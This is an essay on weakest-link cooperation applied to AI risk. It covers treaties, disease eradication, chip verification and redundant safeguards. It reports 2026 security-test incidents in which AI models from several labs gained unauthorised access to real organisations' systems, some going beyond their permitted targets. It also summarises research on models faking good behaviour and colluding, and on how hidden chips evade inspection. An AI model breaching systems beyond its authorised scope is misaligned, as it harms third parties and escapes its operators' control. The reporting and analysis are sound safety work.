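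There is little evidence about those percentages for AI. If an accident does happen, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne want people to use it to win support for a ban, though they do not favour causing or allowing accidents. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this would work reliably. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fault they can fix, a huge one might come too late, and a dangerous system might behave well until it is too powerful to stop. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, cites the handling of COVID as a reason to doubt that people would respond well even to a large and fairly clear warning. If these doubts are right, letting early failures happen would lead to deaths, and people would learn little from the failures.

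The argument also does not apply to every safety measure. A commenter on an online summary of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues objects that the main proposal from people such as Yudkowsky is to pause or stop development. Stopping is more like persuading the climber to come down than giving her chalk. It does not raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, unless development resumes later at a faster pace. So the argument counts against measures that let developers go further than they otherwise would, but much less against agreements that hold them back.

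### The record on nuclear weapons

The spread of nuclear weapons is a useful test, because cooperation to prevent it has been extensive but imperfect. In March 1963, President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and recognised five nuclear states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), almost every other state joined, promised not to build nuclear weapons and kept that promise. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, built nuclear weapons, and so did North Korea, which withdrew in 2003. South Africa also built a few, but it dismantled them before joining in 1991.

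We can't credit the treaty with the whole difference between nine countries and Kennedy's 25. Kennedy was describing a possibility, and he may have been too pessimistic. Many members had neither the means nor the desire to build a bomb, and others relied on American or Soviet protection. Arce and Sandler describe a similar problem with a 1985 treaty on sulphur pollution in Europe. It required a 30 percent cut from 1980 levels, but on average the members had made two thirds of that cut before anyone drafted the treaty.

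The treaty probably helped, because it gave states a reason to believe that their neighbours weren't building nuclear weapons either. It requires members without nuclear weapons to accept international inspections, which makes it less risky for a state to go without a weapon of its own. It is impossible to say precisely how many countries would have built weapons without the treaty, but preventing even a few from doing so would be a substantial achievement.

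The four newcomers have not been fatal, because a state can have a nuclear weapon without using it. A new nuclear state still has to fear retaliation, and even a terrible attack on one city would leave most of the world able to respond and recover. Each additional state adds to the danger, but no single one brings all of it. The danger may grow faster than the number of states, since any two of them could come into conflict. Nine states form 36 pairs, while 20 would form 190. Most pairs are not hostile, but stopping at nine could still be worth a great deal, even though the goal was five.

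Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Even if the risk had been 1 percent every year, the world would have had a 44 percent chance of getting through the past 81 years without a nuclear attack. The record is therefore good evidence that one more nuclear state does not lead quickly to ruin, but it is only weak evidence that the world is safe with nine.

The treaty may also have depended on conditions that do not exist for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux's view that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of weapons. Boudreaux considers a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers see the benefits of shared restraint. Deterrence could also fail, because Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that it requires opponents of roughly comparable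 power, and people may have no way to deter a far more capable AI system. If one such system could defeat everyone else, the first exception to an agreement might be fatal, whereas even the fourth new nuclear state was not.

### Buying time and limiting the damage

Partial cooperation can be valuable even if it only postpones a disaster. Suppose the ten laboratories run their risks every year. At 18 percent a year, a disaster becomes more likely than not within four years. If nine of them cooperate and the risk is 3 percent, it takes almost 24 years to reach that point.

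The value of those twenty extra years depends on how people use them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that slowing down would give states time to solve technical safety problems and help society adapt. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. If the danger ends once the first country finishes, a third year of pause by both countries lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 7 percent to 2.3 percent. Gan chose these inputs to illustrate a scenario, so the figures show how delay could help but don't estimate the size of the benefit.

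*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that a pause of about five years might reduce risk substantially but still be too short. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that a ban on using AI could also create a new risk if research continued, because lifting the ban could release very capable systems all at once, with less chance to test them gradually. A pause that also covered research would reduce this problem.

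Unlike agreements, defences that limit the damage from a failure can work without the consent of the least careful participant. Suppose vaccines, emergency shutdowns or other defences could contain nine out of ten disasters, whichever laboratory caused them. If each of the ten laboratories still had a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of an uncontained disaster would fall from 18 to 2 percent, slightly lower than the 3 percent achieved when nine laboratories cooperated. If the nine also cooperated, the chance would fall to about 0.3 percent.

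Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary measures of this kind can be valuable but doubt they would help much against an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. Harm is usually harder to undo than to cause, and deaths cannot be undone. They make an exception for measures that both prevent and soften failures, such as handles fixed to the rock face, which the climber can use on the way up and grab if she slips. Perhaps the nearest equivalent is a quarantine that stops one infected laboratory worker from starting an epidemic.

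They also argue that these defences could do harm by making the time of failure less predictable. Suppose the damage from a failure equals the square of the number of years until it happens. A failure in year 10 causes 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average damage is 125, even though the average date is the same. The argument holds only if damage keeps accelerating. If 100 units already means that everyone is dead, a failure in year 15 also causes 100 units, and the average falls to 62.5. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI could do things worse than killing everyone, which would raise the maximum damage. But for the disaster that most people fear, less predictable timing would reduce the average damage.

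## Agreements that need every participant

Imperfect cooperation can save lives and provide more time to act, but it cannot eradicate a disease. A treaty with a goal like eradication needs even the country that gains least from it to take part, and the other members may have to pay for that country's share.

### The last country with smallpox

When the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease was endemic in about 30 countries. Ten years later, only Somalia still had it. An outbreak there could bring smallpox back anywhere people had stopped vaccinating, so the other countries' progress depended on one of the poorest countries.

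The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $300 million, according to figures that Scott Barrett takes from WHO's official history. The countries where smallpox was endemic paid roughly two thirds, and international donors paid the rest, about $100 million. WHO had trouble raising the money, even though rich countries saved about $350 million a year once the disease was gone, enough to recover the international contribution within four months.

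Raising money was difficult because the campaign combined two rules. Stopping the disease followed the weakest-link rule, but paying for it followed the summation rule, since a dollar from any donor would do. Suppose a disease survives in only one of ten countries. Eliminating it there would cost 150 but save that country only 100, so the country would not pay for it alone. The other nine would also save 100 each. Any one of them could cover the missing 50 and still gain, but each would rather wait for another to do it. The last country could also hold out for much more than 50, because its success is worth a total of 900 to the others.

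Eradication ended the need for most of this cooperation. WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and countries stopped vaccinating. The disease can stay extinct in nature without further cooperation, but the United States and Russia still have to secure their stocks of the virus, the only declared ones. This matters more than it once did, because most people alive today have never had the vaccine. An agreement to limit a dangerous technology could not end in the same way, because people would still know how to build it.

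### Why polio is still here

The campaign against polio began in 1988, when the disease paralysed about 350,000 people a year. In 2024 there were 99 cases of paralysis from wild poliovirus, all in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the virus is still endemic in both countries in 2026. The campaign has been a great success at preventing paralysis, but it has not yet eradicated the virus, so every country still has to vaccinate its children. In 2021 and 2022, after Africa had eliminated its own wild polio, virus related to a strain from Pakistan paralysed children in Malawi and Mozambique.

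Polio is harder to eradicate than smallpox was, for medical as well as political reasons. Smallpox caused an obvious rash, so health workers could find each patient and vaccinate the people nearby. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread widely before anyone notices. Children also need several doses of the oral vaccine, which contains a weakened live virus. Where too few children are immune, that virus can spread and regain its ability to paralyse, so even a country with no wild polio can become a weak link.

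Vaccinators in Afghanistan and Pakistan have also faced violence and bans on house-to-house visits. Foreign money can pay for vaccine but can't easily secure safe access to every child. Donors have also become less generous, and Reuters reported in October 2025 that the campaign's 2026 budget would fall by 40 percent.

### Paying the weakest member

In *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (2020), the economists Alejandro Caparrós and Michael Finus find that identical countries do not need an agreement, as Varian's model also implies, but countries with different interests do. Such an agreement fails unless some members compensate others.

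In an invented example, three countries each choose a level of protection x at a cost of x²/2, and the lowest level determines how well all three are protected. Each unit of that lowest level is worth 1 to the weak country and 4 to each of the two strong ones. Without an agreement, the weak country stops at 1, and the others have no reason to go higher. The best level for the three together is 3. At that level, the weak country would be worse off by 2 than without an agreement and each strong country better off by 4, so the strong countries could compensate the weak one and still gain.

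| | Level of protection | Weak country | Strong country A | Strong country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| All three join, A and B share the compensation | 3 | 0.50 | 6.50 | 6.50 |
| A stays out, B pays the compensation | 2.5 | 0.50 | 6.88 | 5.75 |

Country A does best by staying out of the agreement. The other two still gain by agreeing on a level of 2.5, which A matches voluntarily while B pays all the compensation. The free-rider problem, which is mild under the weakest-link rule, returns when countries have to share the cost of helping the weakest.

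A minimum-participation clause can prevent this. If the treaty takes effect only once all three countries join, A gets 3.50 by staying out and 6.50 by joining. The clause works only if A believes that the other two would give up a smaller agreement that benefits B.

Such a clause can also leave everyone without a treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Several have not, including the United States and China, so it has never taken effect. The treaty's goal of ending nuclear tests did not really require all 44 to ratify. In the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, only North Korea is known to have tested any.

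### An institution that anyone can veto

Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025), in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, tested whether voluntary agreements help when nobody can punish or exclude anyone. They had 272 people play the minimum-effort game with seven effort levels, in fixed groups of eight. After the first ten rounds, half of the groups could form an institution.

Players first chose whether to join an institution. After seeing how many others had joined, each member had to confirm their membership, and a single refusal dissolved the institution. Each member then proposed an effort level, and the lowest proposal applied to all members. Outsiders chose their own effort at the same time. No member had to make more effort than the least willing member proposed, so joining carried little risk, and no risk if all eight players joined.

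In the last ten rounds, the lowest effort averaged 4.4 in groups that could form institutions and 1.5 in groups that could not. The institutions stopped the usual decline, but groups still fell short of the best outcome of 7.

The researchers also tried a harsher version, in which anyone who made more effort than the lowest player earned nothing. The averages were 3.5 with institutions and 1.7 without, but the difference was not statistically significant, partly because one group without the option chose 7 in every round.

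Players in the harsher game were much less willing to go ahead without everyone. They confirmed only 3 of the 32 institutions that had attracted some but not all of the group, while players in the standard game confirmed 39 of 46. When all eight joined, the lowest effort averaged about 5.5 in both versions. But because players insisted on full membership, groups in the harsher game had no institution in 40 percent of rounds, compared with 11 percent in the standard game.

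A model in the same paper predicts that if players are rational enough, even one outsider will eventually bring everyone down to the lowest effort. But when real people played the standard game, institutions with outsiders often maintained fairly high effort. An agreement that lacks a few participants may therefore be worth trying when a shortfall would be harmful but not ruinous.

A government can sign a treaty and then secretly break it. The experiment left out this major difficulty because the computer automatically carried out whatever the members had agreed.

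### Counting chips

Verification is easier when a forbidden activity needs something large and scarce. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so a treaty could limit the number of calculations in any one training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four specify a limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. The strictest is a thousand times lower than the loosest, which shows how little agreement there is about what is dangerous.

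*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips themselves, because several data centres may be able to share one training run. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could start without new technology, but governments would have to let them in.

Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing. One method is to account for the chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 1 million. If the operator can prove that permitted work took up 6.5 million, only 0.7 million remain, which is too few for the forbidden run.

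Small errors can spoil this proof. If inspectors can confirm the permitted work only to within 10 percent, another 0.65 million chip-hours could be hidden in it, and the total would be enough for a forbidden run. Two data centres with 0.7 million unexplained chip-hours each could also each pass inspection but together exceed the limit, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained hours across all sites.

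Inspectors could check the declared work by repeating part of it and comparing the results. They would need a computing centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which would be hard to build. Another option is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Each group could still run finished models for users, but the groups could not efficiently combine for a large training run.

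### Several layers of evidence

No single method has to be perfect if inspectors can combine several. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that had not yet been through peer review, describe six largely independent layers:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity, such as power use
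- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. States could start using the last three fairly quickly. The three technical layers need much more research, and a determined state could probably get around them today.

Suppose each of the six layers has an even chance of exposing a violation. If they work independently, all six miss it 1.6 percent of the time, and the three that rely on people all miss it 12.5 percent of the time. But those three may fail for the same reason, because a small, loyal team could keep its secret from colleagues, interviewers and spies. If there is a 20 percent chance of such a team, the three layers together miss the violation 30 percent of the time. Adding a technical layer would then help more than adding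 another programme that depends on someone talking.

### When fewer chips are enough

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement must control any collection of chips large enough to break it. Inspectors must therefore stop monitored sites from breaking the rules, bring all newly made chips under monitoring, and find undeclared existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals concentrate on the monitored sites.

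They consider those sites manageable, because inspectors who are unsure what a data centre is doing can insist on shutting it down. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because few companies are involved in making them. TSMC alone makes nearly all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and one company makes the machines needed to print the most advanced circuits.

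Undeclared chips are much harder to find. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They conclude that investigators can find most sites with at least 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's widely used H100, provided nobody is hiding them. Smaller sites are much harder to find. If a state is hiding its chips, investigators cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

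The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, the problem gets worse over time, because as methods improve, developers need fewer calculations to reach the same capability, and the limit has to be lowered to stay safe. In the bookkeeping example, if a dangerous run came to need only 0.5 million chip-hours, the data centre with 0.7 million unexplained hours would no longer pass.

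A lower limit also increases the number of potential violators. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds use more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 such chips need, and that between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 100 kilowatts. Suppose each relevant site has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per year of hosting an undetected violation. The chance of at least one such violation in a year is then 10 percent with 1,000 sites and 86 percent with 20,000.

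If inspectors track all new chips, a hidden stockpile cannot grow, but it can still become more dangerous. Suppose a tenth of the hidden chips break down each year, while more efficient methods halve the number needed for a dangerous run. After three years, 73 percent of the chips still work, but they can do 5.8 times as many dangerous runs as the full stockpile could at the start. Slowing research into those methods would help, though Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of such restrictions to future work.

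Their analysis therefore suggests that an agreement limiting chips would be easiest to verify in its early years. But it covers only technical feasibility, not whether governments would accept the inspections, how rivals would check each other's enforcement, or what they would do after finding a violation.

### When breaking the agreement pays

Detection deters a state only if it would lose more by being caught than it would gain by cheating. Aarne and Petrie (2025) work out when this is true in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose attaching to each AI chip a secure processor that could prove what the chip was doing or block forbidden work. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices,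 but only a 10 percent chance if 100 were compromised.

In their model, two rival states have an agreement, and keeping it is worth 1 to each. If one state breaks it, the other soon finds out and an unrestricted race begins. Winning the race is worth U(W), while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the chance that the state that broke the agreement wins if it does not. Neither state gains by cheating as long as

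U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.9 gives 1.35, so the agreement is stable if the cheater's chance of winning is below 1/1.35, or about 74 percent. The table gives this limit for other values.

| Value of winning | 10% chance of catastrophe | 30% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | No limit |
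| 2 | 56% | 71% | 100% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% | 67% |

Fast detection keeps the cheater's chance of winning close to 50 percent, because the rival can respond before it falls far behind. When the limit is below 50 percent, even immediate detection cannot protect an agreement between equal rivals.

Under Aarne and Petrie's condition, cooperation is stable against a cheater that is certain to win only if P(doom) is greater than 1 − 1/U(W). They also state, incorrectly, that cooperation is stable whatever the cheater's chance of winning once P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W). The two thresholds are equal when winning is worth 2. When it is worth 3, the correct threshold is 67 percent, not 33 percent, so an agreement that meets their threshold could still fail.

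The model probably makes cooperation look too easy in another way, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. Most states would rather lose a race to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.5, the limit in the first example falls from 74 to 61 percent.

A state that is already ahead may refuse to sign. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning, the race is worth 1.08 to it (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8), slightly more than the agreement. Its rival could offer concessions that raise the agreement's value to 1.1, much as rich countries can pay the last country with a disease. If more than two states could win the race, the agreement would have to be worth more than the race to each of them, so its survival would depend on the state that most wanted to win or least feared a catastrophe.

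Aarne and Petrie think chips that only report violations are probably safer than chips that enforce the rules automatically. When a state breaks an agreement that relies on reporting, its rival can immediately do the same. But if a state secretly defeats automatic enforcement, its rival's chips are still bound by the rules, which gives the cheater a longer lead.

### What companies have promised

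In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

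These promises are voluntary. Evaluators can make one company safer even if no other company accepts them. Pacing is more vulnerable to a holdout, because a single capable company that kept going at full speed could overtake the others.

Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page document. The signatories agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have independent board members review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump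 called it "morally binding".

The signatories have since set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports on a White House meeting on 3 December with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

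Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers are outside the accord. It is still useful, because better controls at the six participating companies reduce the risk from those companies. But it cannot ensure that no developer releases a dangerous system.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk, which is much easier than agreeing to a limit. Their presidents ended a September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). They did agree to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue about risks and benefits, according to the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. One investor quoted in the article asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line.

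The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi Jinping called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, neither side can easily show that the other has broken the agreement.

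All other countries are outside these arrangements, but an incident channel does not need them. It is meant to stop the two governments from mistaking an accident for an attack, so it can work with only those two, though either could defeat it by not answering.

A treaty limiting large training runs would be much more demanding. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution quoted by The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States introduced new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and China opposed the restrictions. If the two countries did agree on a limit, that might be enough as long as few others could exceed it. But as the computing power needed for a dangerous system fell, they would have to bring in more countries, and any of them could refuse.

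## How to design a joint project around a fatal flaw

Organisers who cannot count on every participant can still change how much depends on each one. Many methods for doing this come from engineering, where designers expect parts to fail and plan the rest of the system accordingly.

### Fewer parts that have to work

In the earlier example of a product with 100 tasks, workers who each succeeded 99.9 percent of the time still ruined about one product in ten. With only 20 tasks, they would ruin one in fifty. Cutting the number of tasks helps only if designers remove sources of failure. Combining five tasks into one that is five times as likely to go wrong makes no difference.

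Getting rid of a part usually has a drawback. A factory in Utah made Challenger's booster rockets in segments small enough to travel by train, and the joints between the segments could leak. One-piece boosters would have avoided those joints, but the manufacturer would have needed another way to transport them.

Negotiators can simplify an agreement by controlling fewer activities. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of research notes on developing AGI jointly, includes a proposal to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research. Developers could freely improve helpful abilities such as forecasting. Inspectors would have less to check, and companies would have less reason to object. But this requires separating the dangerous abilities from the helpful ones, and the proposal leaves open whether that is technically possible.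 A model that is very good at programming, for example, would probably be useful for AI research too.

Reducing the number of members is often a mistake. A treaty with fewer countries is easier to negotiate, but a country left out can still cause a disaster.

### Backups that fail together

When designers cannot remove an essential part, they can back it up. If three independent safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time. But if a tenth of each one's failures come from a single shared cause, such as a power cut, that cause disables all three 1 percent of the time, which makes total failure about ten times more likely.

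| Number of safeguards | All failures independent | A tenth share one cause | Half share one cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

When a single cause can make all the safeguards fail together, adding a fourth safeguard barely lowers the risk. Halving the frequency of that cause would lower the risk with three safeguards from 1.1 to 0.6 percent.

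A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shows how a common-cause failure can happen. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the foam around some cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems, which were supposed to back each other up. Operators kept the reactor cool with pumps meant for other jobs.

Engineers can reduce this danger by keeping backups physically apart and using different designs, preferably from different suppliers. This costs more, and staff have to learn several systems and get less practice with each.

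### Seven techniques for aligning AI

AI developers also rely on backups, because no known technique makes powerful systems reliably safe. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a study first released in 2025, asked whether the main alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. They considered seven:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training encourages the kind of answers they rate highly.
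- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and adjust the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
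- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task among weaker models, and developers use the results to train a stronger one.

Dung and Mai then listed seven conditions that could make a technique fail. They used existing research and their own reasoning to judge which techniques were vulnerable to each one, without doing experiments. The table gives their results.

| Condition | Vulnerable techniques | Unclear |
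|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
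| Training on a narrow task causes widespread bad behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to use with current methods, but they share five weaknesses. Using all three therefore gives much less protection than three methods with unrelated weaknesses would. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses, but they would probably make AI less capable or much more expensive to train, so a company in a race has a strong reason not to use them. Dung and Mai suggest that a publicly funded project might be better able to accept these drawbacks.

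They also recommend studying whether developers can combine debate with representation engineering, since each avoids most of the other's weaknesses. According to their table, though, both could still fail if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations.

Their most useful practical point is that a less reliable technique can be a better backup. Suppose a developer's main technique fails 10 percent of the time. One backup fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the main technique also fails. Another fails 20 percent of the time, independently of the main technique. The first backup leaves a 5 percent chance of total failure, and the second leaves a 2 percent chance.

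We can't get numbers like these from the study, because it counts a technique as vulnerable if its chance of failing under a condition is more than negligible, and two techniques with the same weakness won't necessarily fail on the same occasion. The table also lists two weaknesses for iterated amplification, but according to the text, deception and collusion may be problems for it too, which would make four.

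Developers also cannot simply use all seven techniques at once, because debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and values together, whereas developers now teach models most of their abilities first. The study leaves out monitoring and testing, which might make better backups because they work differently. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is best used as a list of shared weaknesses to investigate.

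### One contractor, four companies

Testing can have shared weaknesses too. In 2026, AI models from four competing companies got into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. All four companies had used Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models for security risks.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) was the first of these disclosures. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access, affecting three organisations. All six took place in or alongside Irregular's test environment. OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that Irregular had told it about a similar incident on 29 July. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. In September, Google disclosed that a test in May had affected three companies. According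 to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, Google said that Irregular had told it about the incident in late July.

Two other cases from that summer had different origins. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from OpenAI's own research environment. The UK's AI Security Institute intentionally gave models from OpenAI and another laboratory internet access for a test, and the models went beyond their permitted targets.

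In the Irregular cases, one mistake weakened two safeguards. The test environment should have had no internet connection, and the models should have refused to attack real organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their models had been told there was no connection. In fact there was one, and the false information encouraged the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic had also turned off the filters it uses on public versions, because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

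The second safeguard partly worked. Anthropic's newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, and Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Anthropic also says it and Irregular could have checked the connections beforehand and monitored the tests as they ran. Either step might have prevented the incidents or revealed them sooner.

It is not certain how much the cases had in common. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, but Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The accounts are easier to reconcile if the common problem was the internet connection. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular did not say how many incidents occurred in total.

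Irregular also says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but even at that rate, at least one incident can become likely over many thousands of simulations.

Sharing a contractor also had an advantage, because a discovery at one company could quickly help the others. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. The public learned much more slowly. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes the gap between the first disclosure and Google's. If every company used a different contractor, one mistake would affect fewer of them, but there may not be enough skilled testers for that. It would be simpler for each company to check for itself that its contractor's test environment is isolated.

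### When a safeguard causes the accident

An extra safeguard can also create a new way for a system to fail. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems where parts interact in ways nobody can fully predict and problems spread before anyone can step in. Safeguards can make these interactions even harder to predict because they add more parts. For example, the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit partly melted in 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. The metal came from a lining that the reactor's designers had added as an extra safety measure.

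Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of an accident. Each safeguard independently catches 90 percent of these, but also has a 0.3 percent chance of causing an accident that the other safeguards cannot catch. One safeguard lowers the total risk to about 0.4 percent. A second raises it to 0.6 percent, and a third raises it to 0.9 percent, almost as high as with no safeguards.

People may also take less care when they know someone else is checking. The political scientist Scott Sagan has warned about this in nuclear facility security. If an inspector working alone misses 10 percent of faults, but two who rely on each other each miss 40 percent, the two together miss 16 percent, so adding the second inspector makes the system less safe.

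Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic. In the 1980s they began studying organisations, such as air traffic control centres and American aircraft carriers, that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They found that carrier crews trained constantly and checked each other's work. In an emergency, the person who knew most about the problem could take charge regardless of rank, and even junior sailors could stop a landing if they saw something wrong.

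These organisations also rewarded people for admitting mistakes. In one well-known case, a sailor reported losing a tool on a carrier's flight deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent the aircraft already in the air to land elsewhere while the crew searched, and publicly commended the sailor the next day.

This research shows that complex systems can be much safer than Perrow's theory might suggest, but it doesn't refute his warning. The researchers deliberately chose organisations with good records, and carrier crews had learned from thousands of landings and many fatal crashes. A project that cannot survive its first serious failure has no such experience, but it can still copy some of these organisations' habits, particularly rewarding people who report mistakes and letting junior staff interrupt dangerous work.

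### Who may start and who may stop

Larger projects need similar rules about who can start or stop them. Letting anyone start leads to the unilateralist's curse, while giving everyone a veto blocks many good projects. Organisers can avoid choosing between these extremes by setting separate rules for starting and stopping.

Suppose the five actors from the earlier example of the curse are considering a joint project, and each again has a 16 percent chance of misjudging whether it does more good than harm. If they start it, they all judge it again using new evidence, with the same chance of error. All errors are independent. In the table, a good project is "lost" if the actors never start it, or if they start it and later stop it permanently.

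| Who can start | Who can stop | Bad project starts | Bad project starts and never stops | Good project is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any member | Nobody | 58% | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any member | Any member | 58% | 0.006% | 58% |
| Majority | Nobody | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Majority | Majority | 3% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Majority | Any member | 3% | Under 0.001% | 59% |
| All five together | Any member | 0.01% | Under 0.001% | 82% |

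Letting any member stop the project almost guarantees that a bad one will end, but it also ends most good ones. A compromise is to let any member pause the project while everyone examines it once more and a majority decides whether to end it. Under this rule, a bad project starts and is never stopped about 0.1 percent of the time, and good projects are lost about 5 percent of the time. These figures are close to those for a simple majority, but a member who sees danger can act immediately. The drawback is delay, since more than half of good projects would be paused.

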